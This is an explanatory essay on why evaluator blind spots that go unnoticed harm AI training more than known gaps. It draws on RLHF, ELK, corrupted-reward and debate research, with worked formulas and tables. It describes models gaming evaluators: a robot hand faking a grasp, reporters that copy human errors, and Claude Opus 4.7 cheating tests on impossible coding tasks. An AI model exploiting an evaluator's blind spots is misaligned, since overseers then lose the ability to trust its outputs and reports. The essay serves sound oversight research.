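# Why unrecognized evaluator incompetence is more dangerous for AI training than recognized incompetence

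## What it means for an evaluator to know, or not know, that it cannot judge

Developers train many AI models by having an evaluator, which may be a person, another model or a checking program, judge their outputs. Training then makes outputs of the approved kind more likely. No evaluator can judge every output reliably. If someone knows in time that the evaluator can't judge an output, they can send it elsewhere, give the verdict less weight, or leave the output out of training. Otherwise, training treats the verdict like any other. A recurring argument in AI safety is that the unnoticed failure is more dangerous, because training then rewards the model for producing whatever the evaluator wrongly approves.

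In an early example, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) retells the case with a ball. Evaluators sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and they gave positive feedback for the wrong behavior. More care would probably not have helped, because they saw flat renderings of a three-dimensional scene, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out, and could not tell the two movements apart.

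### From verdict to training

The robot hand learned through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training by trial and reward. Casper and colleagues divide it into three steps: people give feedback, a reward model learns to imitate that feedback, and training adjusts the policy to score well with the reward model. (The policy is the model in training, seen as a source of outputs with given probabilities.)

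*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, gives the mechanics. A person sees two clips of the policy's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, on average within three to five seconds. The choice goes into a database as a label. The reward model assigns each clip a total score R, and its training adjusts the scores until the following formula fits the recorded choices as well as it can:

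P(person prefers clip A to clip B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the policy so that it earns higher scores. The changed policy produces new clips, and the cycle repeats.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest, so a single human judgment could affect many scores. For a simulated backflip, OpenAI collected about 900 labels while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience. If a few labels reward a hand for a grasp that never happened, the reward model can learn to give high scores to a hand in that position, including in clips that no person watches.

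For mathematics and programming, developers often skip the reward model and use a verdict directly as the reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of what goes wrong with such verdicts. Typically a program compares a final answer with an answer key, or runs generated code against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. In a common version of the training, the policy gives several answers to the same question, and each answer receives an "advantage":

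advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The formula does not depend on whether an answer deserved its reward, so, as Gupta and Joshi note, the algorithm amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

### One item on two paths

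Incompetence is recognized when an evaluator cannot judge an item reliably and someone knows and records this before the label is used for training. It is unrecognized when the unreliable label is recorded and used for training as if the evaluator could judge the item. Both terms apply to individual items, so a good mathematician may be incompetent on one proof in fifty. An evaluator who cannot judge an item may still guess right. The robot hand in front of the ball is an example of a blind spot, a class of wrong outputs that an evaluator confidently approves.

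Suppose a policy gives four answers to one question. One is correct and three are wrong, and the evaluator cannot judge one of the wrong answers. The advantage formula shows how each way of treating that answer affects training.

| Treatment of the blind-spot answer | Advantage of the correct answer | Advantage of the blind-spot answer | Advantage of the other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged: full reward | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
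| Flagged and discounted: half reward | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Flagged and dropped | +1.41 | none | −0.71 |
| Flagged and rerouted to an evaluator who can judge it | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Without a flag, training reinforces the wrong answer exactly as much as the correct one, and reinforces the correct answer less than it would with a competent evaluator. A developer who sees a flag can discount the judgment, which reduces the error without removing it. The developer can also drop the answer, so that it has no effect on training, or defer it, which amounts to dropping it until someone better placed has looked at it. Only rerouting the answer to a competent evaluator lets the model learn from the mistake. All these options take money, time or data, and flagging a correct answer can discard something useful, but they are available only to someone who knows there is a problem.

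The 2017 system let evaluators flag comparisons they could not judge. Its form offered four responses: the left clip, the right clip, "tie" and "can't tell". The system recorded a tie in its database as an even split, because a tie is a judgment that the two clips are equally good. "Can't tell" is an abstention, so the system left those comparisons out. An evaluator who wrongly feels sure that the hand is holding the ball has no reason to choose "can't tell".

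### Random, systematic and exploitable error

The pattern an evaluator's errors follow is separate from whether anyone knows about them. An evaluator can approve a wrong output, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. Gupta and Joshi write the false positive rate as the probability of approval given that the output is wrong, and the false negative rate as the probability of rejection given that it is correct.

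*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) draws the distinction between random and systematic errors that now organizes much of this work. An error is random if the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the output is correct, and not on anything else about the question or output. A tired rater who occasionally presses the wrong key makes roughly random errors. An error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the question or output, so that it recurs whenever the feature does. Egashira and colleagues built such errors on purpose, for example with a checker that approves any answer containing the word "Certainly".

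Because a systematic error depends on some feature, training can teach a policy to include that feature in its outputs or leave it out. A random error gives the policy nothing comparable to learn. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A trigger such as the word "Certainly" is easy to produce. A wrong entry in an answer key also causes a systematic error, but the policy does not choose its questions, so it cannot make the affected question come up more often.

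The 2017 paper shows how a developer can handle a known random error. Its reward model assumes a 10% chance that the person answered at random. If the formula above gives a probability p that the person prefers clip A, the adjusted prediction is 0.9p + 0.05, which never exceeds 95%, even when clip A is far better. The paper's rationale is that people make slips at a constant rate, however obvious the right choice. Such a constant could not have accounted for the errors in the robot hand case, where the evaluators erred in one direction on one kind of clip.

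Whether an error is recognized is separate from whether it is exploitable. An unrecognized random slip may do little harm, and a developer who knows about a systematic error may correct for it. The argument about danger mainly concerns errors that are both unrecognized and exploitable.

### Who has to do the recognizing

"The evaluator does not know" is ambiguous because a training run involves at least an evaluator, a form for recording verdicts, and a developer who decides what to do with those verdicts. An evaluator may know that it cannot judge, but that knowledge can be lost before it reaches the developer.

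An evaluator may feel unsure but have no way to say so. If the form requires a choice, the database records an unsure choice the same way as a confident one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists this among the common failures of human feedback and recommends offering "unsure" or "cannot judge" options, not penalizing their use, and tracking how often people choose them. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) describes such a form for images of digits, on which the annotator answers "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. Drawing on earlier research, the paper maintains that the "Unsure" option does not encourage annotators to avoid work and that it identifies the items on which models also tend to struggle.

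Whether evaluators report that they can't judge depends on their instructions as well as on whether the interface gives them that option. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) told people rating a simulated pendulum to expect "a lot" of "can't tell" responses, because the pendulum was often off the screen. It told those rating Atari games to keep such responses to a minimum unless they were truly confused. The Atari instruction presumably produced more usable labels, but it may also have led some unsure raters to give answers that looked the same as confident ones.

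When an evaluator is unsure but the form requires a choice, the resulting errors may not be random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that when a response has both strengths and weaknesses, annotators judge it by whichever aspect is salient, and that under time pressure they may rely on superficial features. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that longer answers typically look more helpful and that people typically prefer a fluent wrong answer. So even when evaluators notice that they can't judge a response, their choices can introduce a systematic error into training that the developer doesn't know about.

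A developer may also know of a gap that the evaluators never notice, and can then correct for it. OpenAI did this for the robot hand by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to estimate even for evaluators who did not understand what had gone wrong. Lang and Forré propose a more general remedy. If the developer knows what the evaluator believes happened, the feedback can be applied to that believed behavior instead of the actual one. Approval of a hand in front of a ball then counts as evidence that people value grasping. They work out mathematically when this recovers what the evaluator values and when ambiguity remains. The method requires a model of the evaluator's beliefs, and they concede that nobody can specify those beliefs exactly. The white lines were limited too, because they solved what OpenAI called "this particular problem", and someone had to notice that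 problem first.

When the evaluator is a program, the developer has to recognize what it cannot judge. A program that returns only 1 or 0 cannot flag such cases unless someone adds a third output. Gupta and Joshi mention a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or larger. The checker returns these verdicts without any warning, and a developer who assumes that comparing answers with a key is foolproof has little reason to look for errors.

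### Where the distinction comes from

Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a news briefing on February 12, 2002, according to O'Reilly's *Unknown unknowns*. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) applied it to machine learning, using the example of a classifier that detects hate speech on web pages. People usually looked for a classifier's mistakes by checking the cases where it was least certain. Those cases are the known unknowns, and checking them draws attention away from the mistakes the classifier makes confidently.

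Random checks are hardly better when the mistakes are rare. If one page in a thousand contains hate speech and the classifier is right 95% of the time on each class, people must inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it labeled harmless. They will also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged. Attenberg and colleagues therefore paid people to search for errors the classifier made with high confidence.

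*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) defines a known unknown as a case that a model gets wrong with low confidence, and an unknown unknown as one that it gets wrong with high confidence. In the paper's hypothetical example, a classifier's training pictures contain only black dogs and white or brown cats. The classifier can separate the two by color alone, and it will then label any white dog as a cat with high confidence. This illustrates an assumption of the paper's method, that errors from biased training data cluster in particular regions instead of scattering at random.

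A classifier usually scores cases whose makers ignore the score, but in training, the policy changes in response to it. In item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI published with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns to predict their ratings well must learn those errors too, and will correctly predict high scores for outputs that cause them. He concludes that a system that perfectly maximized such ratings would kill the people giving them. One can accept the premise without the conclusion, because researchers can measure whether rating errors are regular in existing systems, while the conclusion concerns a perfect optimizer that nobody has built.

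### The claim as a comparison

An evaluator that makes more mistakes will usually do more damage, so the claim that unrecognized incompetence is more dangerous is interesting only if the amount of error is held fixed. Suppose two evaluators are each unable to judge the same share of items and would give the same number of wrong verdicts if they had to answer every time. The flagging evaluator records which items it cannot judge, while the confident evaluator labels everything. If the claim is right, the policy trained on the confident evaluator's labels will do worse in an audit, which is a check against a more trustworthy source not used in training.

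A skeptic could object that this test is too easy because flagging keeps wrong labels out of training. A stricter test would include equal proportions of wrong labels and vary only whether their pattern is random or exploitable. Egashira and colleagues ran experiments of this general kind and concluded that the overall error rate does not determine the outcome. Such experiments bear on the claim only indirectly, because random error is a rough stand-in for a gap whose size a developer can know and allow for, as with the 10% in the 2017 paper. The error rates also need to be matched at the start of training, since random error rates stay constant while systematic ones can rise or fall as the policy learns to trigger or avoid the errors.

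There are two arguments that evaluators' blind spots need not do special harm. The first is that many evaluators with different blind spots can outvote each other's mistakes, including those an evaluator would not notice alone. The second is that a person or model with an incentive to find faults can point out an error that an evaluator would otherwise have confidently approved.

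## The theoretical argument: training favors the errors an evaluator does not see

In theory, an evaluator's blind spots do special harm through three effects. Training gives a wrong label as much weight as a correct one if nobody has marked it as doubtful. Optimization can then make a rare kind of wrong output common. Measured results improve while this happens, so nobody has a reason to step in. These effects depend on different conditions, and any of them can occur without the others.

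### Weight

Suppose evaluators label 10,000 answers as correct or incorrect and get 200 of them wrong. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to predict either whether an answer is correct or how the evaluators will label it. If the 200 errors follow a pattern, for example because evaluators approve any proof with a confident last line, a model that predicts the evaluators can fit all 10,000 labels, while a model that predicts correctness misses 200. Training selects for fit, so it favors the model that predicts the evaluators. If the 200 errors are random, neither model can predict them, so both miss 200 labels and training favors neither.

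The pattern also has to be simple enough to be worth learning. One standard way to compare models is to add the bits needed to describe each model to the bits needed to correct its mistakes, and prefer the model with the lower total. At a 2% error rate, correcting the truthful model takes about 0.14 bits per label, or 1,414 bits in all. The model of the evaluators needs no corrections, so its total is lower if describing the pattern takes fewer than 1,414 extra bits, or about 177 characters of plain text. Neural networks do not literally minimize this sum, but the calculation shows why it matters whether the evaluators' errors are, in Yudkowsky's words, "compactly describable".

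*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the term "human simulator" for the model that predicts the evaluators. In the paper's thought experiment, an AI operates the machinery of a vault that protects a diamond. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge whether the predicted footage looks good. Some plans would lose the diamond but tamper with the camera so the footage still shows it. The developers therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People supply the training answers for cases simple enough for them to follow.

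The developers want what Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, a reporter that translates what the AI has worked out about the vault into an answer. The human simulator instead answers with its prediction of what a person would conclude from the footage. The two give the same answer whenever the footage is accurate and the person reads it correctly. When the footage would mislead a person into thinking the diamond is safe, the human simulator reports that it is safe.

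Christiano and colleagues point out that if the people who supply the training answers ever make a mistake, training will favor the human simulator, because it copies the mistake. A developer who recognizes the evaluators' incompetence can drop the doubtful items, which removes the simulator's advantage but does not reverse it. With no mistakes in the data, the two reporters fit it equally well, and it isn't obvious which of them training would find. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one attempt to favor the good reporter by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. But a bad reporter can also pass that test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the footage.

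Christiano and colleagues set labeling errors aside for most of their report. They see many plausible ways to eliminate errors from the training set, and they expect a method that works robustly without errors to tolerate a few. Their optimism about eliminating errors seems better founded for slips than for blind spots. Evaluators who recheck their 10,000 labels will correct most of their slips, but they will approve the confident proofs again.

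A developer who knows which 200 labels are doubtful can give each a tenth of its normal weight, which cuts the human simulator's lead to the equivalent of 20 labels. Even at full weight, the damage is proportional to the error, because a reward model that copies a 2% error still scores the other 98% of such answers correctly. The harm grows only if the policy starts producing more of the outputs that the evaluators misjudge.

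### Concentration

The simplest kind of optimization is best-of-n selection: the policy produces n candidate outputs, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that 1% of the policy's outputs lie in a blind spot and that the evaluator scores them above everything else, including correct outputs. This could happen if the evaluator likes a tone of certainty and correct answers contain honest qualifications. The winner then comes from the blind spot whenever at least one of the n candidates does, which has probability

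1 − 0.99^n

This is 15% for 16 candidates, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500.

Often an evaluator can only pass or fail an output, so the blind spot ties with correct outputs and the developer picks at random among those that pass. If s is the share of outputs in the blind spot and c is the share that are correct, the chance that the winner comes from the blind spot tends to

s / (s + c)

as n grows. With s at 1%, the result depends on how hard the question is. If 30% of outputs are correct, the limit is 3%. If only 0.1% are correct, it is 91%, even though the evaluator wrongly approves only about one in a hundred wrong outputs.

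| Candidates | Blind spot scores highest | Blind spot ties, 30% correct | Blind spot ties, 0.1% correct | Blind spot flagged and dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 16 | 15% | 3% | 15% | 0% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% | 61% | 0% |
| 500 | 99% | 3% | 91% | 0% |

If the evaluator flags the 1% and the developer drops it, the developer loses on average one candidate in a hundred. On the hard question, a search through 500 candidates without the flag almost always ends with an approved output, but that output is correct only 9% of the time. With the flag, the search finds a correct output 39% of the time. Otherwise the evaluator approves nothing, and the developer can see that the search failed.

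Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself instead of choosing among its outputs. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With the standard penalty, known as KL divergence, the policy that best balances reward against drift has the following odds of producing output A instead of output B:

new odds = old odds × exp((reward of A − reward of B) / penalty strength)

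If blind-spot outputs start at 1% of the policy's output and score one point more than everything else, a penalty strength of 1 raises their share to 2.7%. A strength of 0.2 raises it to 60%, and a strength of 0.1 to 99.6%. If they only score the same as correct outputs, training does not change the ratio between the two, but both become more common as the outputs that the evaluator rejects become rarer.

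Under this formula, giving flagged outputs a reduced reward can remove most blind-spot answers. For the hard question, with a reward of 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail, and a penalty strength of 0.1, the final policy's outputs are 91% blind spot and 9% correct without a flag. If the developer gives flagged outputs half a point, they are 6% blind spot and 90% correct, because strong optimization also magnifies the half-point difference in favor of correct outputs. In the earlier example with four answers, the blind-spot answer still had a positive advantage at half reward, but only because wrong answers kept the group's average low. Dropping flagged outputs has no exact counterpart in this formula, since every output needs a score. The closest equivalent is to give them the same zero as rejected outputs, which leaves them at 0.04% of the final policy's outputs.

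*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) gives a general condition for this growth. Gaikwad considers questions on which feedback is unreliable, but the same algebra applies to outputs. As optimization gets stronger, the logarithm of the share of outputs in the blind spot grows at a rate equal to their average score minus the average score of all the policy's outputs. The share therefore rises as long as blind-spot outputs score above average, and levels off once the policy's other outputs score equally well.

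Gaikwad also tries to show how much a flag helps by comparing how many questions a learner must draw with and without one. His minimum without a flag and his maximum with one grow at the same rate as the problem gets harder, so they do not establish that a flag greatly reduces the number. The work is an unfinished draft with placeholders where its figures should be, but the algebra for the growth of the share is standard and doesn't depend on the missing results.

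### Silence

The developer could easily stop this concentration if they could see it. In the next table, 30% of outputs are correct, 1% fall in a blind spot and score higher than all the others, and the evaluator rejects the rest. The developer sees only how often the evaluator approves the winning output.

| Candidates | Winner approved | Winner correct, no flag | Winner correct, blind spot flagged and dropped |
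|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 98% | 88% | 97% |
| 100 | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| 500 | 100% | 0.7% | 100% |

Selection helps at first because it finds correct outputs that a single attempt would have missed. Beyond about ten candidates, real quality falls while the approval rate stays at its maximum. A developer who also tracks the average score will see it keep rising, because the blind-spot outputs score highest. In the evaluator's records, the fourth row differs from the second only in looking slightly better.

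*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), is mainly about errors that nobody detects. It considers a plan in which AI systems do more and more of the research on keeping the next generation of AI systems safe. If nobody found a way to make the next system safe, the researchers would know and could hold it back. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a different failure, in which the researchers may be missing just as much knowledge, but nobody detects the errors in the research, and they deploy an unsafe system in the belief that they have succeeded.

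In most fields, later work exposes errors that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed light to travel. Physicists widely accepted it without evidence until the Michelson and Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. An error therefore stays hidden only if the evaluator is confident and nothing outside the evaluation reveals the error in time. If an evaluator approves a faulty program, the mistake is revealed when the program crashes for its users. An overly optimistic judgment that an AI system is safe may come to light only after the system has done serious damage, so Bowkis and colleagues think we cannot rely on trial and error there.

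### Ordinary questions and the questions that optimization produces

Measuring the evaluator's error rate in advance can mislead a developer who hopes to rule all this out, as Hilton and Irving of UK AISI explained in 2025. They study debates in which two trained models argue before a human judge, and they assume that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions and that nobody knows which ones. They set aside cases where it is known which questions the judge gets wrong, hoping that other methods can deal with those.

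"A small fraction of questions" has no meaning until someone specifies which questions to count. Hilton and Irving contrast a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, with the induced distribution, the questions that reach the judge once the models have learned to debate well. Trained debaters might steer toward strange questions that are very rare in ordinary life and that the judge mostly gets wrong. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore, in their words, "doesn't get you to safety". In ordinary reward training, the policy chooses its outputs but not its questions, so training can similarly produce outputs unlike those used to test the evaluator.

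Stronger optimization can widen the gap between an evaluator's error rate on ordinary outputs and its error rate on the outputs it selects. Choosing the best of n candidates can make any class of outputs at most n times as common as before. An evaluator that errs on 1% of ordinary outputs will err on at most 16% of winners chosen from 16 candidates, and the earlier figure of 15% is close to that limit. With 100 candidates the limit is 100%, so the 1% measurement guarantees nothing about the winners. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% among winners chosen from 500 candidates would require an ordinary error rate of at most 1 in 50,000. To be 95% confident of that rate, an auditor would have to check about 150,000 random outputs and find no errors. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty strength of 0.1, optimization can make a class of outputs up to about 22,000 times as common, rather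 than 500 times.

The better test is to audit what the trained policy produces. Hilton and Irving note that, unlike the natural distribution, the induced distribution is always available, because it can be read off the trained models' behavior. But the audit needs a source more trustworthy than the evaluator, and any further training changes the distribution again. When a commenter asked how anyone could check an assumed error rate on questions with no known answers, the reply suggested putting more resources into some of them, with teams of experts taking more time. It also suggested allowing for more and more error until the method stops making progress on useful work, then backing off a little. The reply conceded that this second option "isn't amazing", since it sets the safety margin by how much error the method can allow for while still making progress.

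Review also changes which errors remain. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to contain hidden errors, partly because training on human approval concentrates errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. To see how, suppose a body of work contains 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each obvious error and a 10% chance of catching each subtle one. One review removes half the errors, leaving 10 obvious ones and 90 subtle ones. A second review by the same person would catch only 18% of what is left.

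Review still improves the work, since it halves the number of errors. Whether training has the same benefit depends on what replaces the outputs that the reviewer rejects. If the policy can produce correct work instead, the total number of errors falls, even as the remaining ones become harder to find. If it cannot, subtle errors replace the rejected outputs, as they did on the hard question above. Bowkis and colleagues expect the second outcome to be common in safety research, where reviewers' judgment is systematically flawed on many tasks. They argue for this but do not measure how many errors reviewers miss. Their examples of misbehavior in existing models are cases that people caught, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat the tests in 45% of trials on impossible coding tasks.

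### What it is worth to know where the errors are

The examples so far compare an evaluator that flags its blind spot with one that doesn't. A developer might instead have partial knowledge, such as roughly how many errors there are but not where they are. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) offers a formal answer to whether such partial knowledge is enough. In the paper's model, an agent moves among states and observes a reward in each. A state is corrupt if the observed reward differs from the true one. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

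If any pattern of corruption is possible, the observed reward carries no information about the true one, and no agent is guaranteed to do well. For every possible world there is a mirror world in which good and bad states are swapped, but the corruption makes the observed rewards the same. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Everitt and colleagues prove that any agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

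Their next result shows that knowing errors are few does not protect an agent that doesn't know where they are. The agent in this case knows that at most two states are corrupt, can move freely, and lives in a world where most states are fairly good. Even if it understands that rewards can be corrupt and tries to maximize the true reward, in the worst case it does almost as badly as possible. With ten risky states, it loses an average of 0.9 points per step out of a maximum of 1. After exploring, the agent settles on the state that looks best, but the same observations are consistent with a world in which that state is really the worst and the best state looks the worst. This takes only two errors, one that makes a bad state look good and one that makes the best state look bad.

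Everitt and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that the agent learns about a state's reward only by being in that state, so nothing contradicts the inflated reward of a corrupt state. Their remedy is to let the agent learn about each state from other sources as well. It can then work out all the true rewards if, for every state, it has at least one source that it knows to be safe. Without such a source, it needs more than twice as many sources as there could be corrupt ones. If two sources might be corrupt, for example, the agent needs five, so that the accurate ones outnumber the corrupt ones, whereas a single source known to be safe would be enough.

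These are worst-case results about idealized agents, so they do not predict how a typical training run will go. The remedy also assumes that corruption depends on the source, not on what is observed. Everitt and colleagues think this is plausible for faulty sensors, but suggest that irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably call for different assumptions. For example, five people who look at the same flat picture of a robot hand would all make the same mistake.

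Lang and Forré address errors in the evaluator's beliefs. Their method treats feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened, so it can recover the right values even when the evaluator never corrects the mistake. In a simplified version of their example, with invented numbers, an evaluator scores computer code that may have hidden security vulnerabilities. Let v be the value that the evaluator places on working code, and let u be the amount that a vulnerability adds or subtracts. Program A works but has a vulnerability that the evaluator misses, so the evaluator gives it a score of 1. The developer learns that v = 1, but u could still have any value, including a positive one, and a policy trained on a positive value would add vulnerabilities on purpose.

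The evaluator then sees program B, which also works, and notices its vulnerability. The evaluator gives it −4, so v + u = −4 and u = −5. The developer can conclude that program A also deserved −4, although the evaluator gave it 1 and still thinks it is fine. Lang and Forré prove that this kind of inference succeeds whenever every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator believes are present in some example.

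The correction works only because the developer knows what the evaluator missed in program A. A developer who assumed that the evaluator had noticed everything would read the score of 1 as approval of vulnerable code. Lang and Forré show that the developer does not need an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. A broader model is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but this suggestion is preliminary and their paper is theoretical.

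### Where the argument fails

A blind spot does no harm in training if the policy never produces an output that falls in it. Suppose the starting model produces such an output once in a billion attempts. A training run with a million outputs then has a 0.1% chance of producing even one, and training cannot reinforce an output that never appears. Rarity offers less protection when the reward is graded. If outputs near the blind spot score slightly higher than others, training can move the policy toward it step by step, with each step making the next more likely. A pass/fail evaluator does not reward this gradual approach unless some of the nearby outputs already pass.

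Plentiful correct answers also weaken the argument, as long as blind-spot outputs do not score higher than they do. In the tied case with 30% correct outputs, blind-spot outputs never make up more than about 3% of approved outputs, however long the search runs. If the evaluator scores blind-spot outputs even slightly below correct ones, strong optimization eventually removes most of them, even if no one has noticed the problem. Everitt and colleagues suggest a way to benefit from plentiful good options even when corrupt ones score highest. The agent picks at random from the high-scoring options instead of taking the top one. If a blind spot covers 1% of outputs and the agent picks from the top 10%, at most 10% of its choices come from the blind spot. However, the agent passes over the best option most of the time, and the method helps little on hard questions, where good options are rare.

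Finally, a large known gap can do more harm than a small unknown one. One evaluator might flag 95% of questions as beyond its competence and judge the other 5% perfectly. If the developer drops the flagged questions and the policy's learning doesn't carry over to them, a policy that starts with 30% correct answers will end with at most 33.5%. A confident evaluator that judges every question yields 97% if its blind spot covers 1% of the policy's initial answers and it scores those errors the same as correct answers. Even if it scores them higher than correct answers, the confident evaluator is still better for best-of-n selection with up to 108 candidates. Beyond that, the evaluator that flags almost everything does better, because adding candidates makes blind-spot errors more likely to be selected but doesn't increase the loss from dropped questions.

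## Training experiments: random errors compared with errors a model can exploit

Neural networks can learn from labels that are mostly wrong. In *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and got above 90% accuracy after adding 100 randomly labeled examples for every correctly labeled one. There are ten digits, so about 10 of every 100 random labels are right by chance. The right digit therefore gets about 11 labels and each wrong digit about 10, and networks can learn from that small difference if they have enough examples.

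The network's tolerance of random labels in that experiment does not show that evaluators' blind spots matter little. The random labels favored no particular wrong digit, and the network, unlike a policy, did not influence which examples it learned from.

### Why random errors mostly cancel out

Let a be the false positive rate and b the false negative rate. Let r be the reward that an output deserves, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If errors are random, a wrong output gets a reward of 1 with probability a, and a correct output gets it with probability 1 − b. One formula covers both cases:

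expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × r

With a = b = 0.2, correct outputs earn 0.8 on average and wrong outputs earn 0.2. Suppose again that one of a policy's four answers to a question is correct. With a perfect evaluator, the correct answer scores 0.75 above the group's mean and each wrong answer scores 0.25 below it. With the random errors, the expected differences are 0.45 and 0.15. Both are 60% (1 − a − b) of their original size, and training still moves the policy in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi note that subtracting the group's mean removes the constant a, so only the scale changes. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the scale a little further.

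Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, call this factor J and work out where training ends up. If p is the share of the policy's answers that are wrong and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then

rate of change of p = −(learning rate) × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

As long as J is above zero, however small, training eventually eliminates wrong answers. If J is zero, the share of wrong answers stays the same on average, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Random errors that leave J positive therefore affect how fast the model learns but not the eventual outcome. Rad and colleagues tested this prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to write Python programs while corrupting its rewards. The model's accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

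A slower rate can still make training much longer. With a perfect evaluator, the equation implies that the share of wrong answers eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 3.2 times as many steps. If the evaluator sometimes rejects correct answers, the share falls in inverse proportion to training time, and the same cut takes ten times as many steps.

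The equation also treats all wrong answers alike. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that a and b may drift during training, and that the equation then gives only the direction of learning at each moment. A blind spot can cause this drift. Suppose a checker never rejects a correct answer and approves only 1% of wrong ones, so J starts at 0.99. If the policy shifts all its wrong answers into the blind spot, a rises to 1 and J falls to 0.

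### What random errors cost in practice

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a random share of them, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with a peak of 75.9% with correct rewards. Training failed when 50% of questions were reversed, where J is zero.

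Another model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, did much worse, falling to 0% on the same test with only 30% of questions reversed. J was still 0.4, so the equation predicts slower learning rather than a collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning before training.

Another experiment supports the idea that Qwen already had much of the ability it appeared to gain from training. Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers altogether and rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First I need to". It still reached 70.2% on MATH-500. Later, once the model had learned to pursue this reward, its accuracy declined because it kept going back over its reasoning until it ran out of space to give an answer.

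*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2026) went further and used completely random rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, but did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse. Researchers disagree about why, but the Qwen model may have seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The 72.0% reported by Lv and colleagues comes from a closely related model on the same test, so it is weaker evidence of tolerance for errors than it seems.

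How errors are distributed within a group of answers also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) corrupted the results of code unit tests in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*. According to Gupta and Joshi, reversing the rewards for every answer in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation score within 2 points of clean training, but reversing them for just 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, and reversed the rewards for whole questions because they thought scattered errors would only slow training.

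One likely reason is that reversing rewards separately adds noise on questions the policy always gets wrong. If the policy gives four wrong answers and the error reverses all four rewards, the rewards are still equal, so the group has no effect on training. If each reward has a separate 10% chance of being reversed, there is a 34% chance that some but not all of them are reversed. Training then reinforces wrong answers at random. These errors should cancel out eventually, but they use up training steps.

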